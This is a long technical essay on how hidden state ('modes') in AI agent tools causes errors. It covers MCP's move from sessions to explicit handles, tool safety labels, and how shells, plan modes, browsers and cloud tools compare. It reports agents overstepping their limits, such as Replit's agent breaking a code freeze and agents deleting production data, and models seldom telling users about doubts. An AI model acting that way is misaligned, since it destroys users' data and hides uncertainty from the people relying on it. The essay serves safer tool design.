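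The tool also has to enforce the mode. An instruction to the model can be lost when the context is summarized, and the model may not follow it even if it is kept, as when Replit's agent violated SaaStr's code freeze. If a task requires a riskier mode, permission can last for a single call, so that the mode ends without a separate step to turn it off, as it does when a user releases the Shift key.

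Enforcement helps only when software can correctly determine whether an action is allowed. Zhang and colleagues found that enforcement raised a large model's success on simulated airline bookings from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that seldom broke the rules. On a benchmark where the software had to judge from free text whether an action was due, enforcement made the smaller model perform worse than it did without help. A tool can reliably enforce "no deletions in production" but would be much worse at enforcing "no deletions the user would regret". Even a clear rule will sometimes block legitimate work, so someone has to be available to lift it.

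### A safer delete

The same redesign applies to a more dangerous pair of calls:

```
select_environment("env_19b42d")
delete_volume("uploads")
```

Staging and production both have a volume called "uploads", so the second call deletes live data if production is selected. If the call passed the volume's own identifier, its target would no longer depend on which environment is selected. That would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where the agent did specify the volume.

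The safer version requires both the volume and the environment. The agent first lists the volumes in staging, which gives it handles and labels, and then requests a dry run. A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it:

```
preview_delete({ environmentId: "env_19b42d", volumeId: "vol_91c" })
```

When a call names both a volume and its environment, the server checks that they match. If the volume belongs to production and the call names another environment, the server refuses. This check would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the agent had stated the environment it believed it was working in. If the agent had instead looked up the volume and copied "Production" into the call, the check would have passed, but a human reviewer could at least have seen the problem.

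If the arguments agree, the preview might read "Would delete 'uploads' in Staging: 412 files, last changed 6 minutes ago". A recent change to a supposedly abandoned volume is a good reason to stop. The server also returns an identifier for the preview, which the agent includes in the actual deletion:

```
delete_volume({ environmentId: "env_19b42d", volumeId: "vol_91c",
                previewId: "prev_55" })
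```

The server uses the preview's identifier as a precondition and rejects the deletion if the volume has changed since the preview. The identifier can also serve as an idempotency key, so if the reply is lost and the agent repeats the call, the server returns the original result. The result includes the volume, the environment, and how long the deletion can still be undone.

For a tool that deletes a storage volume, a separate preview call is safer than an optional `dry_run` setting that is off by default, because an agent that omits the setting would delete the volume when it meant only to preview the deletion. The preview must also use the same code as the deletion to select files, or it may not show what would actually be deleted.

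The new version adds a call, and perhaps a few seconds, to each deletion. The extra step is worthwhile when deleting a volume, but too much for each of a thousand temporary files. A tool could instead preview those files as a group, or let agents delete freely inside one temporary folder.

When an action can be undone, the server should notify the account's owner directly, while there is still time to restore the volume, because users can't reverse a mistake they don't know about. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 older models that an action was reversible, the more cautious ones acted more often. But of the 12 models that acted on one of two matching records, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs.

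## How MCP replaced hidden sessions with explicit handles

Until July 2026, MCP had hidden state built in. An MCP client is the application that runs the agent, and a server is a program that offers the agent tools. A server could store information about a client in a session and use it to interpret later calls. The 28 July version removed sessions and recommends handles instead, much as the criteria above do.

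### What a session held

Under the previous version of MCP, from November 2025, a client first sent an `initialize` request to agree with the server on a protocol version and optional features. The server could then return a session ID, which the client attached to every later request in a header named `Mcp-Session-Id`. The `initialize` step was compulsory, but *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) points out that each server's developer chose whether to issue an ID and store anything under it. The model could not see the ID because it was sent in the header, not in the tool's arguments.

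*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) lists five things that depended on the session: the agreed version and features, questions that a tool had paused to ask the user, subscriptions to updates, the list of available tools, and application state such as a shopping basket. The document, SEP-2567, is one of the Specification Enhancement Proposals through which MCP changes. It covers application state and the tool list, and leaves the other three to other proposals.

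A shop's server might offer `add_item` and `checkout` and keep one basket per session. Neither call specifies a basket, so the session is a mode. The specification did not define when a session began or ended, and client developers made different choices.

| When the client opened a session | What happened to a basket kept in it |
|---|---|
| For every tool call (ChatGPT, and Claude.ai until shortly before the proposal) | It disappeared before the next call |
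| When the application started (most desktop programs and code editors) | Every conversation in the application shared it, and a restart lost it |
| When a web page loaded (typical of web clients) | Reloading the page lost it |

With a client of the first kind, an agent that adds a pair of shoes and then checks out will find an empty basket. With the second kind, if a user puts a birthday present in the basket in one conversation and asks for printer paper in another, the agent in the later conversation will buy both. This is the same problem as the leftover banana in ComplexMCP, except that here the session also determines whose leftover items the agent gets.

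The Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless* reports a talk by Shaun Smith of Hugging Face and Kurtis Van Gent of Google, who lead the group responsible for how MCP sends messages. Smith called sessions "almost a side effect of the transport" and warned that two conversations could share state, so instructions from one could influence the other. Even a careful server developer could not prevent this, because the same server might have to serve all three kinds of client.

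It is unclear how often the problem arose. Smith (2026) reports in *Connecting Context* that only 2% of the sessions opened on Hugging Face's server included more than one tool call. A session with a single call has no later call for remembered state to affect. But some clients opened a new session for every call, which lowered this figure, so it doesn't measure how many users needed state to persist between calls.

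### The basket with a handle

SEP-2567 gives the basket a name that the model can see. The agent makes three calls:

```
create_basket({})
add_item({ basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3", sku: "shoes" })
checkout({ basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3" })
```

The first call creates an empty basket on the server and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`. The agent copies the handle into the second call, and the server replies that it has added shoes to `bsk_a1b2c3`, which now holds one item. The third call pays for only that basket. Two conversations that each call `create_basket` get separate baskets, even in the same application. If the user reopens a conversation the next day, the handle is still in the saved text, whereas almost no client restored an old session.

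MCP has no special type for handles. A handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3` is ordinary text that appears in one call's result and then in a later call's argument. The proposal requires only the removal of sessions, and the rest is advice on designing tools. Several large services already used explicit handles. On Stripe's server, for example, `create_customer` returns a customer ID that later calls use.

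Alexander also recommends avoiding some setter tools, preferring `create_context(cluster="staging")` to a bare `create_context()` followed by `set_cluster(ctx, "staging")`, because it takes one call and never leaves the context half configured. The description of a creation tool should also include how long the resource lasts, and a call with an expired handle should return an error indicating that the handle has expired, so that the agent knows to create a new one.

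The proposal also advises making handles opaque so that clients can't infer meaning from them and models can't guess them. Baskets would then need the readable labels described earlier.

### One basket and several browsers

Suppose a main agent asks three subagents to find a tent, a stove and a pair of boots. They should all add to one basket, but each needs its own browser because they will be reading different sites at once. A session cannot provide both. If the subagents share the main agent's session, they share the basket, but when one opens a page, it replaces the page another was reading. If each has its own session, the browsers are separate but so are the baskets, and the user ends up with three orders. The old specification did not define whether a subagent would share the main agent's session or get its own.

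With handles, the main agent calls `create_basket` once and puts the basket's ID in its instructions to each subagent. Each subagent then calls `create_browser` for itself. The main agent can also pass the same basket ID to a colleague's agent or to a later conversation.

Subagents that share a basket can still race. If the one that found the boots checks out before the others have finished, the order will lack a tent, even though every call named the right basket. The handle only identifies the basket, so preventing an early checkout would also require a precondition on the basket's contents.

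### Why the tool list had to stop changing

Sessions also let a server change its list of tools in response to a call. A database server could start with only `connect_database` and add `query` and `list_tables` after the agent connected. The earlier call then determined both whether `query` existed and which database it would read.

The July version forbids this and requires the server to list `query` from the start. `query` takes a `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns. Without a valid ID, the call fails and returns an error with instructions to connect first. An agent can now keep two databases open and specify which one to query, but the model has to read about tools it can't use yet.

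Alexander's main argument for this rule is that it reduces the number of requests. When any server's list could vary by session, a client had to fetch every list again for every subagent. With 20 subagents and ten servers, that is 200 requests, compared with ten if the subagents can reuse the lists the main agent has already fetched. Lists may still differ between users with different permissions, and may change when a developer updates the server.

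### Scaling and visibility

The people who changed MCP had more than one reason, but the main one was the difficulty of maintaining sessions on a busy service, not mode errors. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which passes each request to whichever copy is free. If one copy holds a client's session in memory, the other copies can't answer that client. Operators had to either send each client to the same copy every time, where a crash could wipe out its session, or keep all the sessions in a shared database.

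*Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (Van Gent and Smith, 2025) had described these connections as a bottleneck in December. SEP-2575, the companion Model Context Protocol proposal that removed the handshake, lists load balancing first among its reasons. Google (2026), which helped lead the work, also presents the change as a response to the scale of its cloud services.

The argument that handles are visible to the model came second. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement recommends handles because "the model can see the handle" and pass it between tools. An earlier Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate also says that a model can combine handles and reason about them. Both posts appeal to experience and give no measurements.

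The difference matters because a server can satisfy the first motive without satisfying the second. The July version makes the protocol stateless, but a server's tools can still have modes. To run behind a load balancer, a shop only has to move its baskets out of the memory of one server copy. It could store a "current basket" in a shared database under the user's account, and `checkout()` would still take no arguments. SEP-2567 lists this as one of two ways to migrate, the other being handles. Storing the basket this way would make the sharing worse, because all of the user's conversations, in every application, would use the same one.

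The protocol's own messages did become more explicit. The Model Context Protocol changelog records the removal of `logging/setLevel`, which set how much detail the server logged from then on. Clients now specify that level in each request. They also include their version and capabilities each time, and SEP-2575 forbids servers to infer capabilities from earlier requests.

Questions to the user changed in the same way. When a tool needs an answer to a question such as "Delete 3 files?", the server returns the question with a block of encoded data, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer and the same block. In the published example, the block decodes to a step number and the names of the three files, so the approved call itself includes the list of files to delete. Toniato (2026), in *The age of stateless MCP*, warns that servers must verify the returned block because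 the client may have altered it.

The change does not make lost replies less dangerous. If the connection breaks during a call, the client has to resend the request under a new ID, so the server cannot use the ID to recognise the repeat. A `checkout` call therefore still needs an idempotency key among its arguments.

### Objections to handles

The most obvious objection is that the model now has to copy identifiers correctly, which the client used to do. Alexander replies that models already copy file paths, web addresses and commit hashes, and that current models do so reliably. This is plausible, but the proposal cites no test. At least the call will fail if the model miscopies a handle, because the wrong handle will almost certainly match nothing, unlike some of the miscopied version numbers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

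Compaction is a harder case because a summary may leave out `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the agent can then no longer name its basket. SEP-2567 argues but does not show that such a summary would probably drop the contents of a session's basket too. The argument is only partly right, because an agent that has forgotten what is in a session's basket can still check out and receive everything, while one that has lost the handle may create a second basket and order only the items it adds after that. A tool that lists the user's open baskets would let the agent recover, but SEP-2567 makes such a tool optional. It also relies on clients to preserve handles through compaction, although nothing marks a handle as different from other text. No published test seems to show how often summaries lose handles.

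Handles also end up in chat logs, in subagents' instructions and in text that people copy. The proposal relies on the ownership check described earlier, so that having a handle is not enough to use it. There is some evidence that sessions were no safer. MCP's official Python software looked up sessions by their ID alone, so another logged-in user who obtained the ID could take over the session.

A server without logins can check only the handle, so the proposal recommends giving these handles at least 128 bits of randomness and an expiry date. The example handle is not random enough, since six letters and digits allow only about 2.2 billion combinations, or 31 bits.

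The last objection is that a server could delete the basket when a session ended, whereas an agent may forget to call `destroy_basket`. The proposal's reply to this objection is its best supported, because it rests on what clients did. Some ended a session after every call, and others kept it open until the user quit the application, so the end of a session was a poor indication of whether anyone still wanted the basket. Servers were already deleting data after a period of disuse. The proposal's sources for these habits are mostly bug reports and forum posts, though, not a systematic survey of clients.

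### How many servers relied on sessions

To estimate how much the change would break, Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers.

| What the server did with the session ID | Share |
|---|---|
| Made no application-level reference to it | 90.0% |
| Used it to find the right connection, with standard code | 3.5% |
| Generated it but never read it | 2.8% |
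| Stored application state under it | 2.5% |
| Used it to route requests through a gateway | 0.7% |
| Tied login data to it | 0.5% |

The share that stored application state could be anywhere from 1.6% to 3.7% because of sampling error alone, and the model may also have misread some of the code. Even so, the sample supports the claim that few developers would have to rewrite their tools.

The 90.0% figure does not show that hidden state was rare. Many MCP servers run as a process on the user's computer and exchange messages with the client through standard input and output. These servers never had a session ID. One of them can keep a browser, or the environment chosen with `select_environment`, in a variable that lasts as long as the process, and it would still count among the 90.0%. The proposal describes these as the most common stateful servers. They still work under the July version,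 though it advises their developers to switch to handles. A process's lifetime is as unpredictable as a session's because the client decides when to start and stop it.

The survey also did not cover setter tools, whose only effect is on later calls. Counting these tools would be more informative about mode errors than counting session IDs, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Adoption since July

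The official software development kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on the day of its release. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub had already switched and no longer needed a database write for every handshake and a database read for every request. Cloudflare added support on release day, and Quarkus, a Java framework, announced support in September. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said support was coming to all of Claude's products, whose directory listed more than 950 servers.

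Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls reached 98 times their January level by August. That figure doesn't show how much of the traffic used the new version, and much of the growth came before its release. The early adopters mostly describe simpler infrastructure. None of them reports how many tools gained a handle or whether agents made fewer mistakes afterwards.

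Sessions still exist. A new client can fall back to the old handshake when it connects to an old server, as Toniato's client does. Smith and Van Gent also expected sessions to move to an optional extension for the few services that need them.

### Labels for dangerous tools

Since March 2025, an MCP server has also been able to label each tool with annotations, which might warn a client about a risky call. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour.

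| Label | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

A client might use a tool's labels to decide whether to run it without asking, if it is read-only, or to warn the user first, if it is destructive. But a server can attach a false label, so clients must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust.

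Even an honest label is limited because it has to cover every call to a tool. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. Its developer has to label it destructive, so the user gets a warning about every harmless read. Splitting the tool in two would fix that, but SEP-1862 instead proposes a `tools/resolve` request, in which the client sends the arguments it intends to use and receives labels for that particular call. For `manage_files` with the action "read", the server would label the call read-only.

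A tool is harder to label when its danger depends on state. For example, `delete_volume("uploads")` acts on whichever environment is selected. The label "destructive" is correct in both staging and production, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. "Idempotent" is also correct as long as the selection stays the same, but if another call selects production before the client retries the deletion, the retry deletes a second volume. `select_environment` itself changes no data, so a developer could reasonably label it read-only, and a client would then run it without asking for confirmation.

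In the earlier notation, a fixed label depends only on the tool's name and a resolved label depends on the whole command c, but the harm depends on E(c, s). A server could look up the selected environment when it answers a `tools/resolve` request, but the selection might change before the deletion runs. Labels work best on tools whose calls already name their targets, because if the call names its environment, a warning about production stays correct however long the user takes to answer.

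Few clients act on the destructive label anyway. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source applications and agent-building kits. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, and in 39 the destructive label made no difference. Of the two exceptions, OpenAI's Codex uses the labels to decide whether to ask for approval, and the other leaves that decision to a language model.

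Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every application asked before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. Destructive tools would run without approval in 5.4% of application-tool combinations, down from 60.7%. Applications would also prompt users in 82.6% of the combinations with tools that looked risky but were not, up from 32.5%.

Developers apply the labels unevenly. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools from 4,838 online servers on the day before the July release. It found at least one label on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45.0% of all the tools and filled in every label on them. Without that publisher, the share of tools with a label drops to 52.8%. A smaller study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*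 (2026), found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

The destructive label was present on 65.8% of the tools in the larger collection, but it was set to true on only 3.1% of all tools. Most of the tools with the label were also labelled read-only, which makes the destructive label meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov also note that the labels have no place for an idempotency key, a way to check whether an earlier call worked, or a way to undo it. None of the four labels indicates whether a tool's effect depends on an earlier call, which a client would need to know to guard against mode errors.

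Proposals to extend the labels are still under discussion. SEP-1862 received a sponsor in January 2026 and became an official draft in February. The MCP interest group on annotations still lists the question of whether to allow labels that change between calls as open. SEP-2567 suggests a later addition that would mark which values are handles, so that a harness could keep them when it compacts a conversation. MCP's list of changes since July contains only minor corrections, none of which concern handles or labels.

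## How shells, browsers and cloud tools measure up

Many of the reported losses began with a shell command, so most of this comparison concerns shells. The tools scored below are three widely used programming agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) and two simpler tools, one that keeps all its state between commands and one that keeps none. The scores are based on dated documents from 2026. Browsers, cloud tools and databases follow without scores, because their discussion is based on how they generally work rather than on dated documents.

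One test case helps distinguish the shells. An agent in a project's top-level folder tries to empty the build folder by running `cd Builds/Xcode` in one call and `rm -rf *` in the next.

### A shell that stays open

Anthropic's *Bash tool* (copy from 2 November 2026) describes a tool for developers who build their own agents. The developer's application keeps one shell process running, so the working directory and environment variables persist between calls. In the test case, the deletion empties the build folder, as intended, provided the shell has not restarted in between.

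Restarting the shell loses the current directory and variables. If the model requests a restart, it gets a message confirming it. But Anthropic's sample code also restarts the shell when a command takes too long, and then the model receives only an error that the command did not finish within 30 seconds. If a slow build times out in Builds/Xcode and the agent runs `rm -rf *` to clear away the half-finished files, the command runs in the new shell's starting folder and deletes whatever is there. This repeats the original accident, with a timeout in place of the user's interruption. Developers who copy the sample could prevent it by adding the restart and the new folder to the error message.

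Developers can't add a folder argument to Anthropic's shell tool, because Anthropic has built the tool's format into the model. Each call contains either a command or a request to restart. The model may also send several calls at once, which the application runs in order. If a `cd` fails, a deletion sent after it still runs in the previous folder.

### A shell that keeps some of its state

Claude Code used to work in much the same way. According to a prompt reproduced in *BashTool*, from April 2025, all commands shared one session, and the model was to use absolute paths and avoid `cd`. Now every command gets its own process, and Claude Code carries over only the working directory, not environment variables. According to Anthropic's tools reference of 5 December 2026, the directory carries over only if the main agent, not a subagent, ran the command in the foreground. The command must also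 have succeeded (exit code 0) and ended inside the project or another permitted folder.

If a command leaves the shell outside the permitted folders, Claude Code returns it to the top folder of the project and adds "Shell cwd was reset to" and the folder's name to the result. When a slow command moves to the background, the result includes a notice that the session's folder has not changed. Both notices reach the model when it might otherwise get the current folder wrong, which is better than leaving it to run `pwd` later.

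The condition about exit codes is harder to track. If the agent runs `cd Builds/Xcode && make` and the build fails, the `cd` has worked but the whole command returns an error. Under the documented rule, the next command then runs at the top of the project. Anthropic doesn't describe any notice for this case. Searches have the same problem because `grep` returns exit code 1 when it finds nothing, so the agent's folder after `cd src && grep TODO *` depends on whether the search found a match.

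Users can turn off the carry-over with the setting that nikiforovall recommended. Every command then starts in the project folder, a much simpler rule for a model to follow.

### A folder named in each call

Gemini CLI starts a new shell for each command and lets the model specify the directory in the call. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, in a copy from 7 August 2026, the `dir_path` argument is optional, and the result lists the command, the directory, the output and the exit code. In the test case, the `cd` has no effect on the second call. An agent that expected it to carry over would empty the whole project and see the directory in the result only after the deletion. If the agent sets `dir_path` to Builds/Xcode, the deletion runs in the right place regardless of earlier commands.

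Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026, according to a notice on Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools* page.

Codex's shell tool also accepts a folder as an argument, `workdir`, which several parts of the software have to handle correctly. OpenAI's *feat: make cwd a required field of Config* explains that the code had treated the folder where Codex started as the session's folder. The change made the folder a required setting, but its author suspected that the tool for applying patches still ignored `workdir`.

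A later bug affected a safety check in Codex. Bolin's *fix: keep shell escalation exec paths absolute* gives the example of a script that the agent runs as `./scripts/hello-mbolin.sh`. Codex might look up that relative path in its server's folder while the shell ran the script from `workdir`, and so check the permissions of the wrong program. The agent had named the folder correctly, so the mode error was in the safety check. Bolin's fix keeps the path absolute throughout.

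Codex users can now change the session's folder too. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026), a third-party article from 21 August, explains that the new `/cd` command changes several things at once:

- Codex may write to the new folder, and the old one becomes read-only unless the user has separately allowed writing there.
- The instruction files for the old folder give way to those for the new one.
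- Relative paths in the conversation refer to the new folder.
- If the folder belongs to another repository, that repository's settings apply.

The software environment does not change when an agent moves from one Python project to another, so the agent may test the new project's code with the old project's packages. In the article's example, `/cd` prints the new folder, the number of instruction files and the folders that Codex may write to, which is the kind of report criterion 4 requires. The command also lets a second operator change the session's mode.

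A June copy of OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists "the wrong working directory" among the setup problems behind many poor results, but doesn't estimate how many.

### A new process for every command

mini-SWE-agent, a research agent from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the programming benchmark SWE-bench, keeps no shell state between actions. According to its *FAQ*, in a copy from 15 March 2026, each action runs in a separate process, so a `cd` or a new environment variable lasts only until the end of the command that sets it. To work in another folder, the agent starts its command with `cd /path/to/project`. The developers report that some models, including Claude, do this without being told to.

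In the test case, a bare `rm -rf *` would empty the folder where every command starts. The safe version puts the `cd` and the deletion in one command, `cd /path/to/project/Builds/Xcode && rm -rf *`. The `&&` lets the deletion run only if the `cd` succeeds. With a semicolon, a mistyped path would produce an error message, but the deletion would still run in the starting folder.

The developers chose this design mainly to solve problems other than mode errors. They had found no reliable way to tell when a command in a running shell had finished. A bad command could also kill the shell, and interrupting a command could corrupt the output of later commands. Using a separate process for each command avoids these problems because the process ends when its command does.

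Restarting a process clears only the state that the process held. It doesn't change files, including the settings files where some cloud tools store the selected account or cluster.

### Requiring absolute paths

The best-known fix for agents losing track of their working directory comes from an agent Anthropic built in 2024 to attempt SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The agent used an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. Models sometimes got relative paths wrong after the agent had left the project's root directory, so Anthropic made the editing tool accept only absolute paths. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the model then used this method "flawlessly".

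Anthropic saw the errors stop, which is first-hand evidence for naming the target, but it did not publish how often they had happened before. The agent's score of 49% doesn't isolate the effect of the change, since it reflects the model, the prompt and both tools together. The shell tool still took only a command, so the change did not protect against a deletion in the wrong folder.

### Scores

In the table, "partly" means a safeguard is optional or covers only some cases. "Depends" means the program the shell runs determines the answer. The score for criterion 2 covers only the shell's own state, not settings that other programs save.

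| Criterion | Anthropic's bash tool (2 Nov) | Claude Code shell (5 Dec) | Claude Code edit tool (5 Dec) | Codex shell (21 Aug) | Gemini CLI shell (7 Aug) | mini-SWE-agent (15 Mar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call must name its target | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| 2. No setter tools | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Readable handles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
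| 4. Result states target and new state | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |
| 5. Sets values, no toggles | Depends | Depends | Partly | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| 6. Preconditions | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| 7. State readable without side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Clear errors, safe retries | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
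| 9. Modes start safe and software enforces them | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |

All the shells do well on criteria 3 and 7, because file paths are readable handles and `pwd` shows the current directory without changing anything. None of them requires an explicit target. Shells are general tools, so their makers can't know which commands will be consequential, and even if a shell required a folder for each command, other programs would still determine what the command does.

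The edit tool does better because it has a single job, replacing one passage of text with another. The old passage must appear in the file exactly once unless the agent asks to replace every copy, so the tool checks that the text the agent wants to change is still there. If a colleague has changed that passage, the edit fails and the agent has to read the file again. Changes elsewhere in the file don't block the edit, and the result mentions them.

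Repeating an edit is usually harmless because the old text is gone and the second attempt fails. But if an edit replaces `timeout` with `timeout_ms`, the new name still contains `timeout`, so repeating the edit produces `timeout_ms_ms`.

Claude Code's shell gets a partial score on criterion 8 for how it handles slow commands. By default, it usually moves them to the background instead of stopping them. The result gives the time limit, a task identifier and the file that will hold the output, so the agent knows that the command is still running and has less reason to start it again.

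### Which kind of shell leads to fewer errors

Vendors and researchers have made claims for both extremes. Mini-SWE-agent's developers write that its limitations cause no problems in practice, and point to its high benchmark scores. An early release, described in *Nano SWE Agent*, resolved 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Bash tool* credited a persistent shell with "strong performance gains" on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It gave no figures with that claim and did not make clear whether the comparison was with a fresh shell for each command or with no shell at all. The November version no longer contains the sentence.

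Neither claim is backed by a comparison that changed only the type of shell, so they don't establish which type causes fewer mode errors. A useful experiment would keep the model, tasks and other tools the same, and count commands that ran in a folder the agent did not intend as well as completed tasks.

The scores can't fill this gap because they count safeguards, and a model trained mostly on persistent shells might still make more mistakes with a tool that scores better. Tools also don't always behave as documented, as the report about Cursor's `working_directory` argument showed.

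### Planning and editing modes

Harnesses have their own modes. "Fix the login bug" is a request for a plan in planning mode and a request to change the code in editing mode. The harness has to show the model which mode is active, but only software outside the model can guarantee that the model changes nothing while in planning mode.

Codex has separate controls for planning and for blocking changes. Plan mode alone relies on the model to follow its instructions. Under a change that Ibrahim (2026) made to those instructions in January, which OpenAI has since revised, the model was not to change or execute anything until explicitly told that the mode had ended. If the user asked for the work to be done, however forcefully, the model was to plan it instead. This prevents accidental switches but can confuse a user who has forgotten that plan mode is on. The operating system enforces a hard limit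 through the sandbox, which OpenAI advises people to set to read-only if they want to plan without making changes.

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), Ronacher found that plan mode repeatedly reminded the agent that it was in read-only mode. The tools for writing files were still available, and he found no other enforcement. By 23 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code blocked edits until the user approved the plan, except in sessions where the user had made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

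The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Ronacher usually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, which is close to the exception. Anthropic may also have added enforcement in the months between the two accounts. Enforcement is still weaker for shell commands, because a second model may approve them in the user's place during planning, and its judgment is less predictable than a fixed rule.

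Plan mode works slightly differently for developers who build on Claude Code. In documentation from 24 November, Anthropic explains that edits to ordinary project files during planning go to the developer's own approval code, even if another rule would allow them. In the TypeScript version, this holds even when the developer has made bypassing possible, unlike in the command-line product. Subagents also stay in plan mode, so the main agent can't avoid the restriction by delegating an edit.

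Gemini CLI has the strictest rule for sessions with a user present. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announced its plan mode in March. This mode restricts the agent to a fixed list of tools. The agent can write only plan files, and by default it has no shell. When the mode changes, the model receives a notice in the tool's result.

In an unattended run, however, the software automatically approves the agent's request to leave plan mode and switches to YOLO mode, in which the agent needs no approval for its actions. Google's *Plan Mode*, in a copy from 22 November, describes this behaviour and gives an example of an unattended run that starts in plan mode with a request to analyse some data and suggest improvements. If the agent decides that its plan is finished, it can begin to carry it out with nobody watching, so plan mode determines only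 how such a run begins.

Approvals also carry over between modes in only one direction. Permission the user gives during planning applies in every mode afterwards, but permission given in an editing mode does not apply during planning. A user who allows a command during planning, when the agent can do little harm, may not expect the approval to be permanent.

Some products only partly enforce read-only planning. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, offers a planning option that blocks the file-editing tools but relies on instructions to keep the shell read-only. Because shell commands can also overwrite files, AgentScope recommends combining this option with a sandbox.

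Users also need to know the mode, and Claude Code has not always shown it correctly. Before version 2.1.202, Anthropic's website and mobile app could show the wrong mode for a remotely controlled session, though approval prompts still followed the real one. As of September, sessions still did not report to the website when they were bypassing permissions, the mode a user would most want to know about. If someone switched to it at the terminal, the website kept showing the previous mode.

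The keyboard shortcut falls short on criterion 5 because Shift+Tab moves to the next mode in a cycle, so its effect depends on the current mode. A user switching to automatic mode may pass through the mode that bypasses permissions. The command `claude --permission-mode plan` always selects plan mode, but it works only when a session starts.

### Browsers and desktops

The effect of a browser agent's action depends on which tab is selected, which element has keyboard focus and whether a dialog is open. The 2025 versions of Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP, two servers that let agents operate a browser, each had a call that selected the tab for later calls to act on. This call is a setter tool, and it fails in the same way as `select_environment`. If two tabs show the settings pages of two customers, a click meant for one customer can change the other's settings.

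Within a tab, calls that name an element are safer than calls that just press a key. The server gives the model a text description of the page with an identifier for each button and field, and the model passes the identifier back when it clicks or types. A key press goes to whatever has focus, so pressing Enter may start a new line, submit a form or confirm a deletion, depending on where the previous action left the focus.

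Screen-control tools are more exposed to mode errors because the model receives a screenshot and replies with keystrokes and coordinates. A coordinate identifies a place on the screen rather than a button, so if a dialog opens after the screenshot, a click on what had been an empty part of the page may press "Delete".

A screenshot shows only some of the relevant state. A dialog that fills half the screen is hard to overlook, but keyboard focus may appear only as a thin outline or a blinking cursor, which can be invisible when the screenshot is taken. Clipboard contents don't appear at all. A screenshot of the page alone also leaves out the address bar, and when a staging site closely resembles production, the address may be the only visible difference.

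A text description can supply some details missing from a screenshot, such as the page's address and which field has focus. The page can still change before the agent clicks, so for a consequential action the agent is better off calling the service directly than clicking through its website.

### Clusters, accounts and databases

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a cluster of computers. Its command-line program, kubectl, sends each command to the cluster in the "current context" unless the command includes `--context`. Running `kubectl config use-context` changes the current context and saves the choice in a file, so the choice persists even if an agent starts a new process for every command. Other terminals normally read the same file, so a user who switches to production in one window also switches the agent in another.

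Of the nine criteria, kubectl fails the first two but does well on the seventh, because a read-only command prints the current context. An agent can avoid the problem by including `--context=staging` in every command. Giving the agent a separate settings file with credentials only for staging is more reliable, because a command for production would have no credentials to use.

Approval rules can ignore which cluster a command targets. A sample rule that OpenAI published for Codex allows commands that begin with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` or `kubectl logs`, whichever cluster they read from. These commands change nothing, but logs from the wrong cluster can still lead an agent to a wrong conclusion. Because the rule matches the start of a command, it presumably would not cover `kubectl --context=staging get pods`, which names the cluster first. An agent would then need approval for that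 command but not for `kubectl get pods`, which leaves the cluster unstated.

The same cloud command can act on different accounts depending on whether the shell keeps environment variables between calls. Amazon's command-line program chooses its credentials by profile, which a user can set with the variable `AWS_PROFILE`. Suppose an agent runs `export AWS_PROFILE=staging` in one call and deletes a database called `main` in the next. In Anthropic's persistent shell, the deletion goes to staging. In Claude Code, the variable doesn't carry over to the second call, so the program uses its default profile, which may well be production. Adding `--profile staging` to the delete command sends it to staging in both shells.

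Git has a comparable setting. The command `git push origin` sends code to whatever address "origin" is set to, and an agent can change that address during a session. Since version 2.1.200, Claude Code's automatic mode has trusted only the addresses that were in place when the session started. Earlier, it also trusted any that the agent had added since. The mode now also blocks `terraform destroy` by default, which would probably have stopped the deletion at DataTalks.Club whichever state file was in place.

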